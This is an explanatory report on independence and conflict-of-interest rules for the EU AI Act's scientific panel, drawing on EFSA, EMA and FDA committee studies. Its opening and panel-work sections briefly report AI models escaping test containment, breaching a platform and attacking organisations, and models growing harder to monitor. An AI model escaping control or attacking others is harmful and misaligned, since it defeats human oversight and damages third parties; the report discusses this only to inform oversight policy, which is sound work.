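# Independence rules for expert panels when most qualified experts work for AI developers

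## What the expert panels do and how a conflict of interest is defined

Public authorities often have to rule on products that their own staff cannot fully judge, so they consult panels of outside scientists. Many of the scientists who know a product best have worked for its maker, advised it or taken its research money. Independence rules determine which of them may serve, on which questions and in what role. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) have each spent some twenty years writing and revising such rules. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has needed working rules for artificial intelligence since 1 June 2026, when it appointed a scientific panel of 60 experts to help enforce the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI.

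Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that in July OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic reported that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission wrote to both companies in October, asking among other things what they had changed since. To judge the replies, it needs people who know how a developer seals off a test environment and how a model might escape it. One candidate might have done this work at OpenAI for four years, left eighteen months ago for a university chair, and kept some of her shares. Few people outside the company would be better qualified, so the Commission would lose knowledge that is hard to replace if it excluded her. But she would lose money if the Commission fined OpenAI, and a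 finding against Anthropic might raise the value of her shares. If she voted, anyone who disliked the outcome would have a reason to distrust it.

### Three bodies and what follows from their opinions

EFSA, in Parma, deals with food. Each of its panels covers a field, such as food additives or genetically modified organisms, and writes scientific opinions, for instance on how much of an additive a person can eat daily over a lifetime without appreciable risk. EFSA's Management Board appoints the panel members for five-year terms, on a proposal from the executive director. The Commission and the member states, not EFSA, decide whether to authorise a product, and they may consider matters that the panel leaves out. The panel's opinion still carries a lot of weight. When EFSA's experts concluded in 2021 that they could no longer consider the white colouring titanium dioxide safe, the Commission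 banned it from food the next year.

EMA's committee for human medicines gives an opinion on each application to sell a new drug across the EU. National governments nominate most of the committee's members, and the committee can co-opt up to five more for expertise it lacks. For a hard question in a specialty such as oncology, it can also consult a scientific advisory group, whose members it appoints from a list of experts. The committee can disagree with the group's answers, and only the committee adopts the opinion. The Commission then makes the binding decision. It rarely departs from the committee's opinion and must explain why in detail when it does.

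Unlike a drug company, the developer of a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT) needs no prior approval in the EU. The law instead places duties on the developer, which it calls the provider, and the Commission's AI Office enforces them. *Article 68* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) makes the AI panel an adviser to that office. Panel members alert the office to possible systemic risks, meaning risks from the most capable models that could spread widely through the economy or society. They also help to develop benchmarks and other tests of what models can do, and advise on which models belong in the systemic-risk class. National market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, can ask for the panel's help too.

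The AI Office needs the scientific panel's help. In June 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The panel is separate from the Advisory Forum, a second body under the Act, where industry has seats alongside civil society and academia. Companies can therefore speak for themselves there, which weakens the case for also giving their employees a voice on the panel.

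The panel's strongest power is to issue a qualified alert. Members can do so when they have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the legal conditions for systemic risk. The law presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of computing work. An alert can lead the AI Office to demand documents, evaluate the model or request changes, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The Commission may also designate the model as having systemic risk, and its provider must then assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to choose a measure or close the matter.

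The AI panel mostly decides whether to start a process, so a conflict of interest would probably do harm by keeping members from sending an alert. Critics can check a slanted EFSA opinion line by line because it is published, but outsiders have nothing to examine when the panel never sends an alert.

### Seats, terms and votes on the AI panel

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. The panel can have up to 60 members, and the Commission filled every seat. Members sit in a personal capacity for two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. They recommend a chair and a vice-chair from among themselves, and the Commission appoints them. The current chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and the vice-chair is Nicolas Moës.

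Nationality rules considerably narrow the field of experts to which the independence rules apply. Every EU member state, along with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, should have at least one national on the panel if a suitable candidate applies, and no country may have more than three. Nationals of these 30 countries must hold at least four-fifths of the seats, or 48 out of 60. That leaves at most 12 seats for other nationals, however many specialists in their countries have no ties to developers. On the list that the European Commission publishes, nationals of the 30 countries hold 49 seats, and the other 11 members come from countries such as Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom.

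The panel needs a simple majority of its members, or 31 votes on a full panel, to issue a qualified alert. A request that the Commission demand information from a provider needs the support of one third of the members, or 20 on a full panel. Only a rapporteur, the member in charge of a particular task, can make such a request. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary, and the AI Office can still refuse it.

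Both thresholds count members of the panel, and the regulation has no provision for members who step aside. If ten withdrew from an alert about one company because of their ties to it, the rule, read literally, would still require 31 votes, now from the remaining 50. Recusal would then have much the same effect as a vote against the alert. The panel can set more specific procedures in its rules of procedure, and whether absent members count is one of the more important questions it could settle there.

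Small groups within the 60-member panel do much of its work. For each task the Commission may appoint a rapporteur and two contributors, and only these three see the confidential material that a provider hands over after a panel request. Where the AI Office acts on an alert, another rapporteur and two contributors advise the Commission on the measures. A conflicted member of one of these groups could shape what everyone else reads, whereas one conflicted vote among 60 will seldom change a result. The regulation partly addresses this risk by requiring the Commission to consider possible conflicts when it assigns tasks. If the Commission hires a panel member to evaluate a model and that job could impair the member's independence on a current panel task, it must give the panel task to someone else.

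### The panel's work so far

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission meant to rely on the panel's alerts during the year from August 2025, when the duties on providers already applied but its full investigative powers did not. However, applications to join the panel stayed open until mid-September 2025 (European Commission, *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel*, 2025). The appointments came only on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so the panel existed for two of those twelve months.

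The panel's first prominent work arose from incidents that summer in which developers had lost control of models. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, to discuss those incidents, how far humans can still monitor what new models do, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. By 12 October the Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies, and Virkkunen had named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

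The panel contributed questions to the requests sent to those two companies. The AI Office asked about every time a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessment, safety and security practices (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models, the most capable of their time, are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

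The meeting of 23 November was the panel's second regular one and the first that members attended in person. The AI Office briefed them on its first enforcement actions and invited them to propose topics. They then began to define their initial work in five areas:

- evaluations of models
- cyber risk
- harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
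- loss of control

The Commission's account of these months contains no qualified alert. So far the panel's influence has come from helping officials ask better questions, which requires neither 31 votes nor 20.

Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, writes that the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies in early December and could open formal proceedings that month or in January, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. Lawyers dispute whether the Act, which exempts research, covers incidents during internal tests. A company facing such a fine would have a strong incentive to check the panel members who advised on its case for undeclared ties, and to challenge the decision if it found one.

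### When an interest becomes a conflict

An interest is any job, payment, shareholding, grant, post or family link that connects an expert to the subject of the panel's work. The imagined researcher has at least two, her old job and her shares, and a research grant from another developer would be a third. Having an interest is not misconduct, and someone must judge how much it matters before calling it a conflict.

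Under EFSA's definition, a person has a conflict when an interest "may compromise, or be reasonably perceived as compromising" their ability to judge independently, and for the public's benefit, the particular matter they are working on for the agency. The European Commission uses almost the same words in its regulation on the AI panel, which refers to an interest that "may compromise or may reasonably be perceived to compromise" an expert's independence, impartiality and objectivity. EMA prefers the term "competing interest".

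EFSA's definition ties a conflict of interest to the subject of the work, so the same interest can be a conflict for one task but not for another. Shares in OpenAI matter a great deal when the panel discusses OpenAI's replies, and hardly at all when it drafts a form for national authorities. The Commission's wording lacks this link. It also belongs to the rule on declarations, where it sets out which interests an expert must declare. The regulation makes officials responsible for managing conflicts of interest but never defines the term. At EFSA, experts declare their interests from the previous five years and the agency screens the declarations for conflicts. On the wording of the Commission's regulation alone, AI experts must first decide for themselves which of their interests an outsider could reasonably worry about, and people tend to be poor judges of how their own ties look to others.

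Both texts cover bias and the appearance of bias. The researcher might go easy on OpenAI because of her shares, or she might judge the case exactly as she would have without them, and an informed outsider cannot tell which. The rules treat the two situations alike because proving bias would require comparing her conclusion with the one she would have reached without the interest, which nobody can observe. Even she may not know whether she is biased, since four years inside a company can teach a person to regard certain risks as normal, with no thought of money.

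This approach can exclude experts who have done nothing wrong, and a determined opponent can find some tie in almost any career. The only safeguard in either definition is the word "reasonably", which limits the test to doubts a fair-minded and informed person would have, excluding what a hostile one might insinuate. How much protection the word gives depends on practice and also on case law, because EU courts apply a related test of their own, objective impartiality.

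Conflicts can also come from outside industry. EFSA bars employees of non-governmental organisations as well as those of food companies. An AI expert employed by a group that campaigns against frontier models would have an interest under either definition, although the Commission's exclusion rule for the panel covers only ties to providers.

### From declaration to check

Both systems handle an interest in five steps. The table shows EFSA's rules and those in the European Commission's regulation.

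| Step | EFSA | AI Act scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Declare | Experts list interests from the previous five years before they start, and update the list at least yearly | Experts declare interests with their application, and update them before appointment and whenever circumstances change |
| Assess | EFSA screens professional activities and financial interests | A secretariat, which the AI Office and the Commission's Joint Research Centre provide, identifies and manages potential conflicts |
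| Exclude or restrict | Bars on some current jobs and investments; two-year cooling-off periods for many other interests; a 25% limit on related private research funding | A bar on jobs and contracts with providers that could affect independence; attention to conflicts when the Commission assigns tasks |
| Publish | All declarations appear on EFSA's website | CVs and declarations appear on a Commission website |
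| Check | EFSA tests a sample of declarations every year; outside auditors review the system; penalties run up to dismissal and a ban on future work | The AI Office may dismiss experts who break the rules; the regulation provides for no routine checks |

Each step depends on the ones before it. If the researcher leaves her shares off the form, nobody assesses them, no restriction follows, and the published declaration is misleading. Only the last step can catch the omission. Publication helps because a former colleague or a journalist may notice what is missing, but they are more likely to notice a missing job that she lists on a public profile than shares that few people know about. The AI panel's rules are thinnest at this last step, and its members' declarations concern companies that, for most of their history, have not been listed on a stock exchange.

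## How many AI specialists have no ties to developers

Strict independence rules seriously weaken a panel only if nearly all qualified people have worked for a developer. Supporters of looser rules say they have, but the evidence only partly supports this. Companies hire most new doctoral graduates in computing and build nearly all the leading models. But universities in the United States alone hire several hundred of those graduates a year, and the Commission needed 60 people. The shortage of independent experts is probably serious in a few fields, above all in how developers secure their own models, and mild in most others.

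### Where doctoral graduates go

The latest figures cover North America and come from the Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs*, part of a yearly survey of university departments. The American departments that replied awarded 2,093 computing doctorates in the academic year 2024–25 and knew the first job of 1,515 graduates. Of those, 935 (61.7%) joined companies, 488 (32.2%) went to universities and 44 went into government. Industry's share of all 2,093 would be 72% if the other 578 graduates had all joined companies, and 45% if none had.

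The share of computing graduates who take jobs at companies has not risen steadily. Among the 63 departments that reported every year, it was 60.4% in 2020, 63.1% in 2022, 54.8% in 2024 and 61.4% in 2025. These figures cover all of computing and include jobs at any company, so they overstate the share who went to work for AI developers.

Figures for AI alone are a year older, and two accounts of them appear to conflict. According to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), the number of new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada rose 22% from 2022 to 2024. All of the growth went to academia, and the share going to industry "stayed flat". But Wally Boston's *AI in Academia* (2026), a commentary on the same report, puts industry's share at 77% in 2022 and 62.75% in 2024. The two accounts agree if the number of graduates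 joining companies stayed flat, rather than the share. For every 100 new AI doctorates in 2022 there were 122 in 2024, so if 77 of them joined companies in each year, industry's share would have fallen from 77% to 63%, close to Boston's figure.

Even in AI, about a third of recent graduates started in academia, and the 488 computing graduates who did so in 2025 would fill the scientific panel eight times over. Few of them would be eligible yet, because the call for candidates asked for professional experience and proven scientific impact. A researcher who starts at a university may also later spend a summer at Google or advise a start-up, and by mid-career, when panels want her, she is more likely to have some connection to a company than she was at graduation. Only 20 of the 1,472 graduates whose location the departments knew took a first job in an EU country.

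### Who builds the largest models

Companies dominate model building much more than they dominate the hiring of graduates. Stanford HAI counts 95 notable models released in 2025, using a list that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles by hand from models that advanced the state of the art, drew many citations or had historical significance. Companies built 87 of them alone, companies and universities built five together, a university built one alone, and two came from elsewhere. OpenAI (19), Google (12) and Alibaba (11) accounted for 42 of the 95. The list is selective, and the number of models is a poor guide to how many people know how to make them. Still, almost nobody learned to train a leading model in 2025 without a company paying for the computers.

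Computing power explains much of this. The amount used to train notable models has risen by several orders of magnitude, and companies trained the models that used the most. Worldwide AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, mostly because large cloud companies are building data centres and developers want to train and run bigger models. A university group can study a large model and fine-tune a small one, but it cannot practise engineering a training run that takes months on tens of thousands of chips.

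Knowledge of how a model was made stays largely inside companies, so outsiders can't get most of it by reading either. Developers released 80 of the 95 models without their training code, and for several of their most resource-intensive systems OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters, the size of the training data or how long training took. Outsiders with skill and a modest budget can much more easily study how finished models behave. Developers offered 45 of the 95 through an API, a paid connection that lets anyone send a model questions and record its answers, and they released many others as files to download.

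This is harder for the EU's panel, which has to fill most of its seats with Europeans. Only two of the 95 models came from Europe, one from France and one from the United Kingdom, so a European who has helped to train a frontier model has probably done so for an American company.

### Eight fields, unevenly supplied

"AI expert" covers people with little in common, and the scarcity of independent experts differs between groups. The European Commission's 2025 call for experts named eight fields and required candidates to show expertise in at least one. The table lists these fields with examples from the call. The last column is a judgement based on the nature of the work.

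| Field | Examples in the call | Can people learn it outside a developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of models | Benchmarks, adversarial testing, studies of how much a model helps its users | Mostly yes, with access to the model |
| Risk assessment methods | Risk modelling, safety cases | Yes, partly from older industries such as aviation |
| Technical mitigations | Safety fine-tuning, filters, watermarks, incident response | In part: the techniques yes, company procedures seldom |
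| Misuse and deployment risks | Chemical and biological weapons, manipulation, discrimination, fundamental rights | Yes, in laboratories, public agencies and law or social science faculties |
| Cyber offence | Finding software flaws, autonomous attacks | Yes, in security firms, universities and state agencies |
| Developers' own security | Preventing theft of a model, or its escape | Only general security skills |
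| Emergent risks | Deceptive behaviour, containment failures, self-replication | In part, on models that outsiders can reach |
| Measuring compute | Estimating and verifying the computing work behind a model | In part, in supercomputing centres and cloud companies |

The eight fields do not include training large models. The Commission was looking for people who can examine what developers do and test their claims, which does not require having built a model. That weakens the argument that a panel must include people who build models, although someone who has never seen a training run may be unable to tell whether a developer's excuse is valid.

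In fields with many independent experts, a strict rule excludes almost no expertise that a panel needs. Without ever taking money from an AI company, a virologist can judge whether a model's answers would help someone make a dangerous pathogen, and a lawyer who studies discrimination can judge whether a model discriminates. The harder task in these fields is finding people who know enough about AI to see what is new about the risk.

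Specialists without ties to developers are hardest to find in the field of developers' own security. A specialist in network security knows how to guard valuable files, but the arrangements that keep a model inside its test environment exist only at the few companies that test such models. The summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic fall in this field. The candidates who know most about it are current staff, whom the panel cannot have, and former staff, whose knowledge quickly goes out of date because companies rebuild their systems every few months. Rules on past employment therefore most limit the panel's access to the expertise that is hardest to replace.

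For now, the panel can do much of its work without that expertise, because outsiders can supply most of what it needs in four of the five areas where it has begun work. The fifth, loss of control, depends heavily on that expertise because containment failures are partly failures of a developer's security.

### When an academic counts as having a tie

A university post does not make someone independent of industry. Kai Zenner, a European Parliament adviser who took part in the AI Act negotiations, discussed the issue in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025), before the Commission had chosen the panel. He argued that the best people in the field often have some contact with companies through research grants, policy work or contracts for red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). He saw no problem in this, provided that enough members had no such ties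 and the panel was impartial as a group.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) starts from much the same premise but reaches the opposite conclusion. *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* cites Jonathan Kanter, then a senior official at the US Department of Justice, who said it was "increasingly rare to encounter a truly neutral academic expert". It also cites David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency, who holds that conflicts of interest cannot be managed and must be eliminated. If neutral academics are as rare as Kanter suggests, a panel that follows Michaels's rule will struggle to fill its seats. Kanter was also speaking of many fields, and neither Zenner nor ICCL counts how many AI academics have ties to developers.

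Any count would depend heavily on the definition of a tie. The declaration form attached to the European Commission's call covers jobs, consultancies and unpaid posts in the past five years, seats on scientific advisory boards, and research support, including non-monetary support, to the expert or to "the research entity to which you belong". A professor who has never dealt with a company, but whose institute accepted free cloud computing from Google three years ago, would have to declare that support on the form. She would have no tie under the membership rule, which covers only current jobs and contracts with providers.

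Large computer science departments commonly take company money, so few of their AI researchers would probably count as having no ties under the form, though most would under the membership rule. People who disagree about whether independent experts are rare may be counting the same professors differently.

Experts can also have more indirect ties to developers, through charitable donors. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, September 2026) reported that the United Nations' AI panel had close links to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies that the panel had assessed. A test that included such links would count many AI safety researchers as having ties to developers, because their small field depends on a few large funders. Whether any of these ties changes an expert's judgement is a separate question with its own evidence.

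### Who sits on the Commission's panel

The European Commission found 60 members for its panel, which is the best evidence against the claim that independent experts are scarce. Hundreds of people applied, according to Zenner, even though current employees and contractors of developers could not. Candidates who met the criteria but did not get a seat went onto a reserve list. The Commission says most members work in academia and the others come from independent research, civil society and organisations linked to the public sector.

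Announcements from two research institutions support this for a fifth of the panel. ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers, lists ten panel members with posts at universities or research institutes. The University of Cambridge names three panel members who currently belong to its Centre for the Future of Intelligence. One of them, José Hernández-Orallo, is also on the ELLIS list, so the two lists cover 12 people. The lists also show that the nationality quotas are less restrictive than they seem, because they depend on citizenship, not place of work. Alessandro Abate, an Italian, works at Oxford, and Hernández-Orallo, a Spaniard, works at Cambridge. Zenner had doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus could each supply an expert ready for frontier AI. Both have a member on the panel, but membership alone does not prove that these experts are ready for it.

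The European Commission described the members as having experience in frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and societal impact, but put no number on any of these. A useful count would ask of each member:

- Have they ever held a paid job at a company that develops general-purpose models?
- Do they lead or work for an organisation that evaluates such models?
- Have they helped to train a model that was among the most capable of its time?

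Members' well-known careers give a minimum count for two of these questions. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton used to work at OpenAI, so at least two members are former staff of a developer. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research and Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, both of which test advanced models for dangerous behaviour, so at least two have led organisations that do evaluations. The true totals are probably higher. The third question is harder to answer from outside, since it is seldom clear from a job title at a developer whether someone worked on a training run. More information may be available in the members' published biographies and declarations.

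A past job at OpenAI does not show how a panel member will judge the company, since some staff leave because they disagree with their employer. Some evaluators also have ties to developers, because their organisations work under contract to the companies whose models they test.

The panel's membership shows that the Commission could assemble a competent group without developers' own employees, which refutes the strongest version of the scarcity argument. It is weaker evidence about stricter rules. The Commission barred only current jobs and contracts, so its success does not show how many of the 60 members would have qualified under a ban on anyone who had worked for a developer in the past two years, or on anyone whose institute had taken a developer's money. Each member also had to qualify in only one of the eight fields, so a full panel might not cover them all and could, for example,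 have nobody who knows how a frontier developer contains a model under test.

The Commission could find out how much expertise the panel would lose under stricter rules. It has declarations from everyone who applied, including the people on the reserve list, and could sort them by field and type of tie. If the reserve list held several people who knew developers' security and had been out of industry for two years, the panel would lose little expertise under a cooling-off period. If it held none, the Commission would have good reason to look for another way to hear from people with that knowledge.

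## What industry ties do to expert judgement

Excluding experts with industry ties is worth the lost expertise only if the ties change their conclusions. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. These committees of outside experts vote publicly on individual drugs, and an official reads out members' financial interests before each meeting, so anyone can compare votes with ties. The studies suggest that some members with ties lean slightly towards approval, most strongly those who had worked only for the drug's maker. Those members seldom decided the result, and they tended to be more accomplished than their colleagues.

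### Votes on drug committees

In *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (2006), Lurie and colleagues examined 221 drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of them, at least one voting participant declared a conflict. To see whether conflicts affected votes, they chose one question from each of the 76 meetings with a yes-or-no vote on a particular drug. They excluded unanimous votes and meetings without conflicts, which cannot reveal a difference, and compared the votes of members with and without ties within each remaining meeting.

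Three years later, Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues repeated the analysis under contract to the FDA, using 172 meetings up to early 2008 (*Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings*, 2009). The table gives the relative risk from each study. A figure of 1.10 means members with ties were 10% more likely to vote for the drug than members without. Brackets show the 95% confidence interval, and if it includes 1, the difference may be due to chance.

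| Member's tie | Lurie and colleagues | Ackerley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| To the drug's maker | 0.74 (0.39–1.39) | 0.85 (0.66–1.10) |
| To a competitor | 1.20 (1.12–1.28) | 1.13 (0.98–1.29) |
| To either | 1.10 (1.03–1.17) | 1.07 (0.95–1.21) |

The overall effect is small and, in the larger sample, no longer clearly different from zero. Lurie, testifying for the consumer group CSPI (2024), called the relationship he had found "small". Oddly, members with ties to a competitor leaned towards approval, even though they might gain from a rejection (middle row).

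A simulation supports this result. Lurie and colleagues ran it 100,000 times, assuming that each member with a competitor tie was as likely to vote yes as the members without ties at the same meeting. Under that assumption, members with competitor ties would be expected to cast about 29.5 yes votes, but they cast 36. In the larger sample, they would be expected to cast 82.5 but cast 95. Chance alone would rarely produce gaps that wide.

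The FDA concluded that members were voting against their own financial interests, and took this as evidence that money did not sway them. Lurie and colleagues suggested that any tie, even to a rival, might be a sign of sympathy with the industry. They also pointed out that their data included only 11 meetings for testing ties to the maker, and that the FDA may have screened out the people with the closest ties. A rival may also benefit when the FDA accepts a type of drug that the rival is developing.

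### One company or several

Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, had far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. She also separated members with ties only to the sponsor, the company seeking approval, from members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors. The odds of a vote for the sponsor were 1.49 times as high among members with sponsor-only ties as among members with none. The odds ratio was 1.16 for members with ties to both, a difference that could easily be chance, and 4.97 for members who had served on advisory boards for the sponsor alone.

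The Incidental Economist's *Doctors' Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014) gives these results as probabilities. The average member had a 52% chance of voting for the sponsor, a member with ties only to the sponsor 63%, and a member who had sat only on the sponsor's advisory board 84%.

Dependence on one company explains the difference better than the idea that payments from rivals cancel out. Someone who advises five companies can disappoint one of them without losing much, while someone with a single client may come to share its hopes for the drug. If votes simply followed money, a member paid by both companies would gain from approval through one and lose through the other, but members with ties only to competitors should have voted against the sponsor more often, and Pham-Kanter found no sign that they did. The Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest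 Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014) reports that members who had received speaking fees or similar honoraria from both sides had lower odds of voting for the sponsor than members with no ties. Selection could also explain the difference, since many companies seek out the leading experts in a field, while a company may invite people onto its advisory board because they already like its product.

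The difference between 1.49 and 1.16 is small, and failing to detect a bias does not prove that there is none. Still, the difference helps explain why other researchers found no clear effect. The Searle Civil Justice Institute's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2013) covered 5,719 votes and found that experts with conflicts voted for approval 64.2% of the time and other experts 62.6%, a gap that could be chance. From 2002, however, 89% of the conflicts in its sample involved a competitor, and only about 11% involved the sponsor alone. An average over all conflicts would hide a strong effect in so small a group.

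The institute has an interest of its own. Zuckerman pointed out in *FDA Panels* that its money came from Daniel Searle, a former chief executive of the drug company GD Searle. The votes are public, though, so anyone can check the count. In *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies published between 2006 and 2022 and judged the evidence on members' votes mixed.

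### How often members with ties decided the result

A lean in individual votes matters less if the committee would have reached the same result anyway. When Lurie and colleagues excluded members with conflicts of interest from the count, no result changed, although the margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 of 43 meetings. Ackerley and colleagues found seven changed results in a larger sample of 139 meetings. Six created or broke a tie. The seventh, a nine-to-six vote on giving the nasal flu vaccine FluMist to young children, went from a majority in favour to a majority against.

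Averages can hide an important exception, a 2005 FDA committee's votes on three COX-2 inhibitors, a type of painkiller, after evidence that the drugs could harm the heart. Members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the votes of members with conflicts, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. The samples of Lurie and colleagues and of Ackerley and colleagues exclude this meeting because the FDA classified it as a general meeting rather than one about a specific product.

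Recounting votes without the members who had ties also assumes that those members influenced nobody else. Both teams looked for such influence by testing whether committees with more conflicts voted for drugs more often, and neither found a clear relationship. But their tests could not detect a persuasive member who changed a few minds at one meeting.

### Whether declaring a tie corrects for it

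EFSA and the Commission publish experts' declarations, partly so that readers can allow for possible bias. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports a laboratory test of whether people can do this. Participants guessed the value of the coins in a jar and earned more the closer they came. Advisers who had a better look at the jar suggested a figure to them. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others earned more when it was high, which gave the second group a reason to exaggerate. Only some of the participants whose advisers profited from high guesses knew this.

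Advisers with this conflict inflated their figures more when the people guessing knew about it. The people guessing discounted the advice, but by too little to offset the extra exaggeration, so disclosure could hurt the people it was supposed to protect. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers exaggerated more because they expected their advice to be discounted and because, having warned the other person, they felt morally free to push harder. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) reports later experiments on both mechanisms.

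Other experimenters have found that disclosure reduced bias when the audience learned afterwards how good the advice had been and advisers could build a reputation, or when the audience could punish bad advice. Sceptics reply that these experiments made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying. Disclosure can also put pressure on people to follow the advice. A patient who turns down a drug trial after learning that the doctor has a stake in it may seem to be accusing the doctor of corruption.

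An expert panel falls between these experiments. Its members meet repeatedly and care about their reputations, and the officials who read their advice are professionals. But they seldom get the feedback that made disclosure work. If the AI panel sends no alert about a model and nothing goes wrong, nobody learns whether its members judged the risk well or were lucky. Members may also find it awkward to openly discount a colleague's opinion because of a declared shareholding.

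The FDA's experience shows the limits of disclosure outside the laboratory. In 2002 it began requiring advisory committee members to state the type and amount of each interest at meetings on specific products. Lurie and colleagues found that compliance rose to at least 94%, which told the public more about the voting members, but recusals and the rate of conflicts hardly changed.

### Opinions that came before the tie

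None of the voting studies assigned ties at random, so they can't show that a tie changed anyone's mind. A cardiologist may join a company's advisory board because early results convinced her that its drug works. Her vote would then reflect an opinion she held before the company paid her. This kind of selection is easiest to see among members of the public who speak at the meetings. Gentilini and colleagues report that the odds of favourable testimony were between 3.0 and 6.1 times as high among speakers with financial conflicts as among those without. Sponsors had sometimes paid for the conflicted speakers' travel, which they have little reason to do for critics.

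Selection probably doesn't fully explain the link between industry ties and judgement. The Incidental Economist describes research on doctors who attended two all-expenses-paid symposia on new drugs. Of those interviewed, 85% said the trip would not affect their prescribing, yet their prescriptions for the drugs nearly tripled, far more than the national increase. A fixed preference cannot explain a change in the same doctors' prescribing, although they may also have learned something useful at the symposia.

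The choice of rule depends on why industry ties and bias go together. If a tie creates the bias, selling the shares or waiting a few years should reduce it. If experts with ties already agreed with the company, those measures would change little, and a panel would do better to balance its members' views.

### What it costs to exclude people

A member with ties may vote for a drug because she understands the data better, so a vote for approval is not in itself an error. *FDA Advisory Committees* (Golec and Cooper, 2015), a follow-up to the Searle study, compared members' votes with the FDA's final decisions. When the FDA approved a drug, members with conflicts were about 40% less likely to have voted against it. The paper took this as a sign of sound judgement, but members who were biased towards approval would also score well on this measure. The FDA's decisions are also a poor independent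 check on the votes, because the agency fully follows its committees' recommendations 84% of the time, according to *Innovation Adoption by Committee* (Canen and Iaryczower, 2024).

Members with ties tend to have stronger records, whether or not their votes are better. Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta (2007), in *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees*, scored 124 members on an index of experience, publications and citations. The 32 who needed a waiver to take part despite a conflict averaged 0.40, and the other 92 averaged 0.31. The gap equals about 260 extra publications, or nearly 14 more years of experience. Kyle and Camara, in *Experts and Financial Ties*, estimated each member's skill and bias separately and found that members with ties had more of both. They also estimated that removing the ties would only slightly change the chance of a vote for a drug.

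The best measure of what panels lose by excluding experts with industry ties comes from a 2007 American law that sharply limited conflict-of-interest waivers for members of FDA advisory committees. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found that members' average expertise then fell sharply, and that members became more likely to vote for approval, the opposite of what Congress wanted. The rise in approval votes is harder to attribute to the law than the fall in expertise, because the committees also switched around that time from voting one by one to voting simultaneously. More approval votes also do not necessarily mean more mistakes.

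Supporters of strict rules argue that regulators stop looking for independent experts too early. Wood and Mador concluded that there were plenty of qualified scientists without industry ties (reported in Medical Xpress, 2013). FDA staff and former members told auditors at the US Government Accountability Office that the agency and the companies wanted the same leading experts. The auditors also found that the FDA relied heavily on word of mouth and might have recruited more easily by searching more widely.

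Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta searched for replacements for 17 members with conflict-of-interest waivers. In about 88 hours they found 70 possible replacements, whose average expertise score of 0.54 was higher than that of the members with waivers. But many of the 70 probably had ties of their own, and nobody asked whether they would serve. More encouragingly for rule-makers, a member's expertise was not significantly related to the dollar value of the conflict, so a committee might lose little expertise by excluding only people with large interests.

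Replacing members does not guarantee better decisions. Canen and Iaryczower used transcripts from 2007 to 2020 to model how committees learn and vote, then simulated committees made up of government scientists or of members from top research institutions. Neither change improved accuracy in all cases. The worst committees performed poorly almost entirely because of how their members weighed wrongful approval against wrongful rejection, rather than because of poor information.

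### What may carry over to AI developers

Applying these findings to AI is an inference, because a drug committee answers a fixed question about one product from trial data, while the AI panel helps decide which questions to ask. Whether an expert has one tie or several probably still matters. A researcher who left OpenAI with shares and has no link to any other developer resembles the FDA member who advised only the sponsor. An academic who has done small contracts for four developers depends less on any one of them, so there is a case for treating her ties more leniently when the panel discusses a single company.

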